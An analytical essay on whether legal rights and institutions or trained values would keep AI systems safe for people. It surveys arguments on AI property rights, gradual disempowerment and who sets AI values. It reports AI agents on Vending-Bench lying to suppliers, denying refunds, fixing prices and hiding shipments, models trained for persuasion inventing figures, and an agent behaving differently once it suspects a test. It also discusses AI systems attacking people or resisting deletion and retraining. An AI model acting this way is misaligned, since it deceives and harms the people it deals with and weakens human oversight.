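Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry more about good law for AI systems than about good values. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a place where their skills sold well, goods were cheap and thieves were rare, rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about selling their skills, but just as much about thieves. People will be like the emigrant while AI systems still need them, and like the retiree afterwards. Hanson thinks that if AI systems get what they want mainly through trade, and settle their own disputes under the law they share with people, what they want hardly matters.

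In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI system could be disastrous even if it was merely indifferent to some human values. Hanson saw three possible reasons for this fear, all of which apply to foreigners too. The first is an inherited fear of strangers, which he thinks has little relevance now that people trade with strangers under contracts and treaties. The second is that rich newcomers may outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but different values reduce this competition, because newcomers who prefer mountains won't bid for those houses. The third, which he takes more seriously, is the risk of war and theft. He says people have reduced both by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, which doesn't require them to be alike.

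Hanson later added that he wasn't claiming values make no difference, only that obsessing over them makes it harder to worry effectively. He recommends that people and AI systems live among each other, so that alliances include both, and that the same institutions govern both with as few formal distinctions as possible. The American state bans on AI personhood write a formal distinction into law, contrary to his recommendation.

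Law can't fully replace training, because whether a system obeys the law depends partly on how developers trained it. One commenter told Hanson that developers who can build robots that value obeying the law might as well give them other good values too. Courts and police can deter systems that don't care about the law only if those systems can't overpower or evade them.

Hanson's argument is also mostly about people's safety and comfort. Suppose people own 2% of everything, AI systems own the rest, and the law fully protects all property. In a very rich economy, 2% could pay for a wonderful retirement, which is roughly what Hanson expects. But the AI systems would control the other 98%, so their values would determine how most of the world's resources are used. Law would mainly make people better off if those values turned out badly.

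### Why the powerful might protect people who are no longer useful

The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted Hanson. She expected law to protect people while AI systems were about as weak as people, but not once the systems were far more powerful. A simple calculation supports her doubt. An AI system gains by taking a person's property if the property is worth more to it than the cost of the theft plus whatever the person would have produced. Once machines do everything better than people, that could soon be true of nearly everyone.

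Grace partly changed her mind because this calculation is about one AI system facing one person. Law works through a large group whose members have committed in advance to side with whoever is under attack. She found two reasons such a group is hard to break up, and neither depends on human nature.

Plotters have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AI systems and a plotter needs 50 allies. If each system it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them does is about 8%. If there are only three systems, the plotter needs one ally and has a 95% chance of getting away with it. (These invented numbers assume that the systems decide independently, which copies of one model might not.)

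The other reason is that a successful theft sets a precedent. The winners now belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob its weakest members, so many of them could be robbed next.

Grace was less sure how much law also relies on compassion and conformity, which AI systems might lack. She suggested testing this by looking at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thought they usually fare much better than they would without law, but said she hadn't looked into it closely. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because useless humans in a world of indifferent machines would be in much the same position as those groups.

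Grace also argued that both protections are weaker when there is an obvious line between two groups. Members of the stronger side can then guess who will join an attack without having to plot, and they may believe that the robbery will stop at that line. She therefore thought people would be safer among a wide range of AI systems and mixtures of human and machine, and that separate laws for humans and AI systems would be a terrible idea.

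### Salib and Goldstein's game

Under present law, companies own their AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes violent conflict the default. They consider AI systems that have somewhat different goals from people, can plan strategically, and have some chance of winning a fight but could also lose.

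A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and it may legally delete or retrain the first one. The system can't pursue its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. Neither side can safely make a limited attack, because the other could recover and strike back. The model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another, and gives each a choice between attacking and leaving the other alone:

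| AI systems | People | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with contract rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Attack | Hold back | AI systems 5,000, people 0 | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| Hold back | Attack | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | AI systems 0, people 5,000 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, through trade |

Under present law, AI systems and people face a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI system expects people to hold back, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If it expects them to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and people face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening the systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

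The result depends on assumptions that Salib and Goldstein state, including that a surprise attack benefits the attacker and that attackers have an advantage over defenders. They accept that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Protecting AI systems only from the worst treatment, such as deletion, would not reliably solve the problem. People could still make the systems work for them, but might keep 3,500 and leave the systems 1,500. The systems would obey because war would bring them only 1,000. But if attacking a side that holds back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to prevent a rebellion. The arrangement would then fail, because people would be left with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. The systems would also have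 good reason to expect people to take back their gains later, since those gains come entirely out of people's share.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from a trade. People could sell an AI system some computing time in return for a vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract not to start a war wouldn't be useful, since no court would be left to enforce it. In the model, each trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The systems would also need property rights, to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them.

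Salib and Goldstein don't account for the possibility that people and AI systems may value later gains less, and say that including it would in general just mean more trades. With their numbers, this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, all future trades are worth a total of 3 ÷ d, which is above 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. For partners who trade once a day, that is about 20% a year. An AI system that expected people to have nothing left to sell after four years would also do better by attacking. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from trade would make peace easier, but rights alone don't guarantee that enough trade will follow.

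Even if they do, both sides could still attack, because neither wants to hold back while the other strikes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Suppose all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI system that assigns probability p to people keeping the peace expects 6,000p from trading and 1,000 + 4,000p from attacking, so it should trade only if p is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, p needs to be above only one sixth. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while they could still profit from exploiting AI systems, because giving up that profit would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

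### Whether people will have anything to sell

The gains in this model depend on AI systems continuing to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage might make this happen, even after AI systems can do every job better than people. For example, suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

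An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Suppose a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If chips are scarce, it may pay people to look after its servers so that it can use every chip for finding primes. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, so if energy is scarce, keeping them alive uses power that the system could use to find primes. Salib and Goldstein admit that the system would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable system would instead solve its energy shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors.

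Comparative advantage shows only that some trade is worthwhile, not that people can live on what they earn from it. Hanson himself mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep.

Rights could also help AI systems become powerful enough to ignore people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, and would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Fines could deter a system that has money to lose. They also suggest that people prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than people.

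However, the less AI systems would lose by fighting a war, the less they need to offer for peace. If a war between two equally strong sides would destroy 20% of all resources, each side can expect 40% from fighting and should accept any settlement that gives it more. If the AI systems instead have a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they can expect about 94%. People could then keep at most about 6% in a settlement, unless the AI systems also stood to gain from future trade with them.

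Peace would also make AI systems' values matter more for how wealth is used. In the successful version of the game, the prime-hunting system ends up with over 5,000 to spend on finding primes. That is much better for people than a war, but nearly half of what the two sides produce might go to something people don't care about. Granting these rights would increase the wealth AI systems direct and their discretion over it. The duties attached to the rights would restrict dangerous purchases, but not harmless spending like the search for primes.

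### Assadi's fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also wants AI systems to own property, but the protection he describes would cover even people with nothing to sell. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His first example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

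Assadi's main example of what happens when property stops being safe is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation doesn't explain the whole decline, but the Bolsheviks did retreat from the policy within a few years.

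Assadi expects AI systems with savings of their own to draw the same lesson. If they robbed people, each would have to worry that the others might rob it. This is close to Grace's point about precedents, but it adds that AI systems would have this worry only if they owned something.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work and could fight back. If people produced nothing, he argued, AI systems could take their property without disrupting the economy, and "those who produce nothing" would be an obvious limit on whose property was taken. Assadi answered that AI systems will become obsolete too. A model that does useful work today can expect newer ones to replace it eventually and will then live off its savings, just as people do, so it would be foolish for it to help establish that those who produce nothing lose their property.

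This answer is clever, but it requires AI progress to continue long after people become obsolete, and it fails if developers can keep upgrading older systems. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan pointed out that engineers can design an AI system for upgrading from the start, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

They then considered a coalition of the strongest systems, which do 60% of all work and never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thought the weaker systems, which do the other 40%, might strike or demand higher wages if the coalition robbed people. Filan replied that the coalition could destroy the weaker systems and run copies of itself on their computers, which makes conquest more tempting than it is for humans. Assadi said the weaker systems could wreck those computers first, and that small models might always be cheapest for simple, repetitive work. Neither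 could say how hard it will be to wreck a valuable data centre.

A coalition of all AI systems against people would avoid that fight. Assadi argues that rights make such a coalition less likely, because denying rights to every AI system gives them all a common grievance. He also doubts that they could coordinate perfectly, since even rational parties hide information and can't always commit to keeping promises. A large difference in skill need not lead the stronger party to seize the weaker one's property either, just as Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organised than he is.

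The ice cream seller is safe partly because neither he nor Amazon controls the police. No police force could constrain an AI system that became stronger than everyone else combined, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails there. He puts the chance of runaway self-improvement in software at 5 to 10%, because a system improving itself that quickly would have to use existing chips and produce all its own data. If AI systems gain power gradually, there is more time to make them part of the same property system as people.

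### Conquests and broken treaties

Stronger societies have often taken weaker ones' land. The worst example Assadi discusses is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. European colonists slaughtered much of its population in a short nineteenth-century war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He thinks taking everything may have benefited the conquerors in this case. In his view, the two sides had no common legal system, and the Tasmanians had no central authority that could make a treaty. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

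The Cherokees had treaties with the United States. They adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, as President Jefferson's policy had encouraged. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration removed them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that the removal wasn't in America's own interest, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the later wars were costly. He therefore doubts that rational AI systems would do the same. But even if the removal was a mistake, the Cherokees still lost their land, which shows that the cost of breaking promises doesn't always stop the stronger side.

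Filan raised a related worry in the AXRP interview. Each kind of AI system might have only a 0.5% chance of trying to rob people. With 100 independent kinds, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%, and one robbery could make the next more likely. Assadi agreed that this chain reaction was somewhat concerning, though he hoped the other AIs would stop the first thief to protect the system.

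Assadi also gave examples of conquerors who left people their property. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Mongols dropped a plan to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture. These examples show that conquest rarely means losing everything. They are weaker support for the idea that people with nothing to offer are protected because others fear being next, since the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern and the Chinese farmers paid taxes. An example of a conqueror sparing people who had nothing to offer would support that idea better.

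Assadi also argues that property rights would make developers work harder on alignment. If an AI system could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building a system that would pay it voluntarily. Filan replied that a company able to do this could probably make the system do whatever the company liked, so people would hardly need the protection of property rights. Assadi thinks the first systems will be fairly easy to align but that later generations will drift, and he wants property rights in place by then as insurance. The systems would still have as much discretion over their savings as in Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

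### Losing control without anyone breaking the rules

All these arguments are about stopping AI systems from robbing or attacking people. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described a different danger, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI systems replace people in all three, these institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system does what its user asks.

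Companies need workers and customers. As AI systems take over the work, wages become a smaller part of total income, and people's spending matters less to companies. Supplying other automated companies, or their owners, becomes more profitable. Suppose the retired teacher asks her fund manager for the best return, and it buys shares in companies that have replaced their staff. Those companies use some of their profits to lobby for cheap land and electricity, and her own bills rise even though her manager followed her instructions perfectly.

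Songs, religions and other parts of culture have also needed people to pass them on, and a religion that ruined its followers would tend to lose them. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly read on their own, so ideas could spread without doing people any good. An AI companion app might do very well by keeping lonely people talking, even if it left them lonelier.

Governments need workers to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and officials to carry out orders, so strikes and mutinies can bring a government down. If automated companies paid the taxes and machines did the policing, elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring them. Oil states give some idea of the problem, since many of their rulers need little from their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

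Each of these changes can make the others worse. Voters can normally respond to a harmful industry by regulating it, but that is harder if the industry funds the government and AI systems produce most of what voters read. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how a state that can do without its people would behave, because nobody has yet seen one.

A common reply is that rich people already keep control of their wealth without working. An heir who has never had a job can hire managers and lawyers, and obedient AI systems would be cheaper and perhaps more loyal. They could also warn people about harmful political changes and help them organise opposition. This reply is good for one heir in today's society but weaker if everyone lives this way, because the heir's property is safe partly thanks to judges, police officers and taxpayers who do work. It also doesn't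 apply to people who own no capital. Even if everyone owned some, each investor might still prefer the highest return, and their combined choices could weaken everyone's hold on the state.

Assadi's 2026 defence of property rights strengthens this reply, because it gives AI systems a reason to protect people who live entirely off their investments. But the defence works much better against open robbery than against slow losses. If new taxes and fees reduced these people's wealth by 3% a year, few AI investors would panic, yet half the wealth would be gone in about 23 years.

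Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens keep their property even where they can't vote, because taxing them too heavily would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The same comparison is worrying for people who have nothing to offer, since a state that ran on machines would lose very little by taxing them heavily. The comparison therefore supports Kulveit's side at least as much as the reply.

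Kulveit and his colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have over each institution, limiting the influence of AI systems where it grows too large, and strengthening human influence. This would be easiest early, while governments still depend on workers.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to have any discretion, so limiting their discretion wouldn't prevent it. In the middle case above, AI systems can freely use 12% of all resources. If weaker institutions made the other 88% serve people a tenth less well, the loss would be almost 9% of the total, or nearly three quarters of what the systems freely control. Obedient systems would carry out each step of that decline. Systems with better values might counter it, for example by telling the teacher what her investments were paying for, but only if their developers and owners allowed them to.

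## Finding out who sets the values of AI systems

Developers can give AI systems better values only if doing so does not put them out of business. A company that trained its systems to protect strangers at its customers' expense might lose those customers to a less scrupulous rival. If companies have almost no room for such choices, the alignment proposal would fund research that they could not use without losing too much business.

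### Customers, regulators and developers

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that customers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems more than developers will. Companies usually sell what customers want, and those that don't tend to lose business to rivals. Companies also have to obey the law. Barnett points out that both pressures already affected products like GPT-4, and he sees no strong reason to expect them to stop.

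Barnett suspects that people who disagree with him imagine AI arriving in two stages. In the first, companies sell limited products under ordinary commercial pressure. In the second, one team builds a general AI system and decides its values almost alone. Barnett instead expects today's products to become more general gradually, without that second stage. If he is right, anyone who wants to influence their values should worry less about the morals of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and more about the laws and markets OpenAI operates in.

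This favours the institutions proposal, but less than it seems to. Barnett assumes that someone has solved the technical problems of alignment, and customers can get an honest AI system only if developers know how to make one. His claim is about who chooses the values, so it's compatible with funding research into how to train AI systems to have them.

Barnett also grants some exceptions. Training the best models costs so much that a few companies may dominate, and their customers would have few alternatives. A government might take over and monopolise AI development. Developers could become extremely rich, which would give them political power whatever their customers thought. He thinks these are reasons to care somewhat about developers' motives, but still expects their values to play a relatively minor role. One commenter thought he underrated the last exception, because powerful AI might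 weaken governments' monopoly on force, and developers would be well placed to take advantage.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, gives developers a much larger role. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems, often without strong views about how the systems should decide. He said a handful of companies currently determine how the systems use that discretion. Wiblin suggested it might even be a handful of people inside those companies.

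MacAskill describes a range of possible systems, from a hammer, which its owner can use to drive in a nail or break someone's skull, to a system with goals entirely of its own, which helps people only when it is paid or chooses to. Current systems already fall somewhere between the two. They may refuse to help design a smallpox virus, or push back when someone wants help hiding an affair. The company could be blocking the smallpox request simply to protect itself. The pushback on the affair is better evidence that developers are free to choose a system's values, because hiding an affair is legal and the customer would presumably prefer a system that helped.

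Barnett is probably right about the traits that customers notice, and MacAskill about the rest. A customer notices when an AI system loses her order, but she is much less likely to change provider over whether it mentions her brother's interests when she asks for help with their father's will. Developers can train the system to mention them or not and keep her business.

Barnett's argument also depends on who the customers are. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes an article in which Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Most people would then need savings or public support to remain customers. The market would still shape AI systems' values, but towards what the owners of capital wanted. If a government monopoly replaced the market, customers would matter even less. In that case, MacAskill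 would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, partly because governments writing the rules together would be unlikely to make the system loyal to one head of state.

### Whether incentives have already decided

Barnett and colleagues go much further in their essay comparing humanity to a stream. They consider several technologies inevitable, including AI systems that can replace workers entirely. Someone still has to operate a better vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no person present. A country that refused such robots would fall far behind.

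They discuss two apparent exceptions. America nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas could do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning is a harder case, and they accept that people have held back. But cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They expect restrictions to fail where the advantage is quick and overwhelming. For example, Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

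Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI systems for individual users, replies that societies often fail to use technologies within their reach. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built excellent roads, but never made carts. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any technology people gave up that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. That objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and his colleagues treat cloning differently on the grounds that any competitive advantage from it would arrive slowly, a reason that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

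Drago's best example is renewable energy. It couldn't compete with coal at first, but governments subsidised it and engineers improved it until it could. He hopes for something similar with AI tools that help workers instead of replacing them. People who fear losing their jobs would pay for such tools, and skilled researchers are scarce enough to choose which kind of AI they build. He can't guarantee that this will work, and he admits that it needs to happen soon, since people who have already lost their incomes can't buy much.

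For the foundation, the energy example supports a focus on institutions more than on values, because subsidies made clean power profitable without anyone having to change coal companies' values.

Jan Kulveit replies that the essay treats humanity's inability to act together as permanent. People may become better at coordinating, partly with AI's help, and could then deliberately choose which technologies to build. He sees a race between people working on coordination and people working to make human labour worthless. He suspects that anyone who has staked a career on the second project will find it hard to see that there is a choice. Other commenters give examples of successful restraint. China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries, though foreigners had strong reasons to want it, and nuclear powers have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War and avoided using the weapons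 that remain.

These examples show that incentives can take a long time to prevail. A delay would be valuable if people used it to learn how to train better systems. But even if Barnett and his colleagues are entirely right about automation, that doesn't determine what values the automated workers will have. A factory owner who is certain to buy robots may still have several kinds to choose from. The key question for value alignment is whether robots with worse values sell better, and researchers have begun to test that.

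### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article they were working from.

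For each item, a model wrote two versions. A second language model simulated an audience of 20 different people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task. A third language model checked the pitches for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for figures that weren't in the source.

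Some results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The Qwen posts are the clearest case of competition and deception rising together. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. But Llama also became more popular on social media with fewer invented figures, so popularity doesn't always require invented figures.

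El and Zou make the effect sound more dramatic in their abstract, where they report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% rise amounts to only three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the checking model three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had identical rates.

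The additional flagged pitches also explain little of Llama's extra sales. Even if each one had won a contest it would otherwise have lost, together they would account for only about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from better writing or from exaggeration too mild for the checker to flag. A developer could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all the extra sales. In Qwen's posts, the additional flagged messages could account for at most about 3 points of a 7.5-point gain, so removing them might reduce the gain more.

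Real people also favoured the trained model's pitches, saying in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%) that its description would make them more likely to buy. However, only 38 people made those choices, and none of them received a product and found out whether the description was true. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims, which would weaken the effect.

The results also varied with the simulated audience. The first audience consisted of short biographies, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with a list of ages, incomes and education levels, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%. But invented figures in election speeches didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

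El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service. OpenAI blocked the election task but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. This incident is better evidence of who sets the rules than the study's averages are, because it shows that a developer was willing to turn away a paying customer over election speeches while leaving other kinds of persuasion to the market.

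### AI agents running vending machines

El and Zou's models wrote one message at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents a simulated vending machine to run, mainly to test whether they could do a simple job for a long time. All of them sometimes failed, for example by forgetting orders or misreading delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered. Petersson also wanted to know whether AI systems could acquire capital, which they would need in many of the scenarios people worry about.

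The AI testing company Andon Labs now runs a harder version. An agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may ask for refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, called the arena, several AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

The table below gives average balances from agents trading alone, though some of the conduct occurred in the arena. The balances for the last three models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and most of the others come from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

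| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | Fixed prices and sent rivals to expensive suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Broke agreements with rivals and ignored valid complaints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
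| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, at $15,515. The leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,000 either way for Opus 5, so small differences mean little. The last three models in the table also played four arena games against one another. GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of the other two models. All three deceived suppliers, but they didn't fix prices.

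Earlier models often fixed prices. Opus 4.6 got rivals to raise the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short. In July, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and soon coordinated prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke its agreements 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. After dropping its deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices.

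Counting broken promises can be a misleading way to measure bad values here. An agent that promises its rivals to keep prices high and then breaks the promise deceives them but saves its customers money. The wholesale scheme is worse for customers because it could keep prices high without requiring any trust.

### Different conduct under the same incentive

Models with the same instructions behaved differently, even when they came from the same developer, so the incentive to make money doesn't fully determine conduct. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more aligned than the Claude models before it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a few weeks later, Claude Fable 5 returned to the deceptive bargaining that Opus 4.8 had largely given up. Fable 5 told one supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist, and planned to make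 a competitor dependent on it for stock. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 started any price-fixing when competing against Fable 5 in the arena.

These comparisons are good evidence that training affects how a system competes. It is harder to tell whether honesty costs money. Opus 4.8 may have earned much less than Opus 4.7 because it was more scrupulous, but it was also bad at dealing with agents that tried to exploit it, according to a post listed by Backlist, and a trader can be honest without being gullible. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The account comes from Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. In the most recent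 comparison, GPT-6 Sol earned 56% more than Opus 5.5, but both deceived suppliers, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

The developer may not have chosen the conduct either. TechFeed notes that days before Andon Labs published its July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic used different tests. But if Anthropic wanted an honest trader and got one that invented competing offers, that conduct was a side effect of training that nobody caught, and neither the market nor the developer chose it on purpose. Better training methods and tests would help with this problem, whoever chooses the values.

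### What a simulated market cannot settle

The agents' instructions may explain much of their conduct, because Andon Labs tells them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. A model that lies to suppliers under that instruction may be obeying a ruthless owner, like the system in an earlier example that obeyed a warlord. Repeating the runs with an explicit ban on deception would show how much of the lying comes from the instruction. El and Zou's study is more informative here because their models were instructed to be faithful and some still became less faithful.

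Neither study lets competition select among models over time. An agent that ends the year with little money isn't replaced by a copy of the winner, and no owner compares the results and switches to another model. A better test of selection would give next year's machines to each model in proportion to this year's profits, then measure how quickly the share run by dishonest models grew. It would also need courts that could fine cheats and suppliers who warned one another about them.

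Some agents also suspect that the market isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) described a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and ranked twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs does include suppliers that cheat and go bankrupt. But a low score earned this way is weak evidence of how the model would trade in a real shop, and a suspicious model might also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching. According to TechFeed, Petersson doesn't think it's safe to excuse a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that it knew it was in a simulation, either. Nobody has established that AI models separate a simulation from the real world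 as reliably as people separate a video game from real life.

AI agents running real shops have failed in less sinister ways. In December 2025, in work that grew out of Anthropic's Project Vend, one Claude agent ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* while another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business was soon ruined. This suggests that competence was still the more urgent problem for an agent facing real customers at the time, though a single kiosk can't show what thousands of competing ones would do.

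### What developers have done under pressure

Companies' decisions are evidence about real markets, though there are few such decisions and the motives behind them are mixed. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Customers didn't write it, so the company at least believes it has some choice over those values. But a constitution describes what a developer intends, and the vending results suggest that a model can behave differently.

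In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The structural position predicts this kind of retreat, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue. But competition evidently hadn't removed the ability of OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, since both paused some of their training that summer and autumn, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, at a commercial cost.

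A short pause can be affordable even in a fast race. If a company's revenue doubles every year, a pause that delays everything by one month would leave its revenue at any later date about 6% lower than it would have been. A leading company could survive that large loss. Pausing for a month every year would be much harder, because the loss would compound while rivals kept going. If the rivals paused too, each company would lose less relative to the others, so agreements and regulation could give them all more choices.

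The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will pay for good values. An accident caused by an AI system can bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so a purely selfish company might also pause. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up revenue to prevent a harm that no court, regulator or customer would blame on it. Such harms are hard to notice, so there may be more examples than anyone knows.

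### What the market rewards

A simple calculation helps predict which values survive commercial pressure. Suppose an AI sales agent can gain $100 for its owner by lying. If a regular customer has a 50% chance of discovering the lie, and would then take away $1,000 of future business, the lie costs an expected $500 and isn't worth telling. If the customer is a tourist who will never return or write a review, the lie costs almost nothing. In general, a harmful act pays when

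g > p × L

where g is the gain, p is the chance that the victim finds out and can respond, and L is what the response would cost.

Reliability does well on this test. An agent that forgets orders hurts its own owner, who will notice and switch to a better agent, so developers would work on reliability without the foundation's help. Agents that obey their owners also sell, for much the same reason.

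Honesty to customers is profitable when they can check what they bought and take their business elsewhere. El and Zou's audience could do neither, so some fabrication was unsurprising. Whether honesty to suppliers is profitable depends on whether they would discover a lie and how badly the agent needs those suppliers. The vending agents lied to suppliers about hard-to-verify things, such as a rival's quote. Reputation systems, audits and easy refunds would raise p, so institutions could make honest AI systems more competitive without changing the AI systems themselves.

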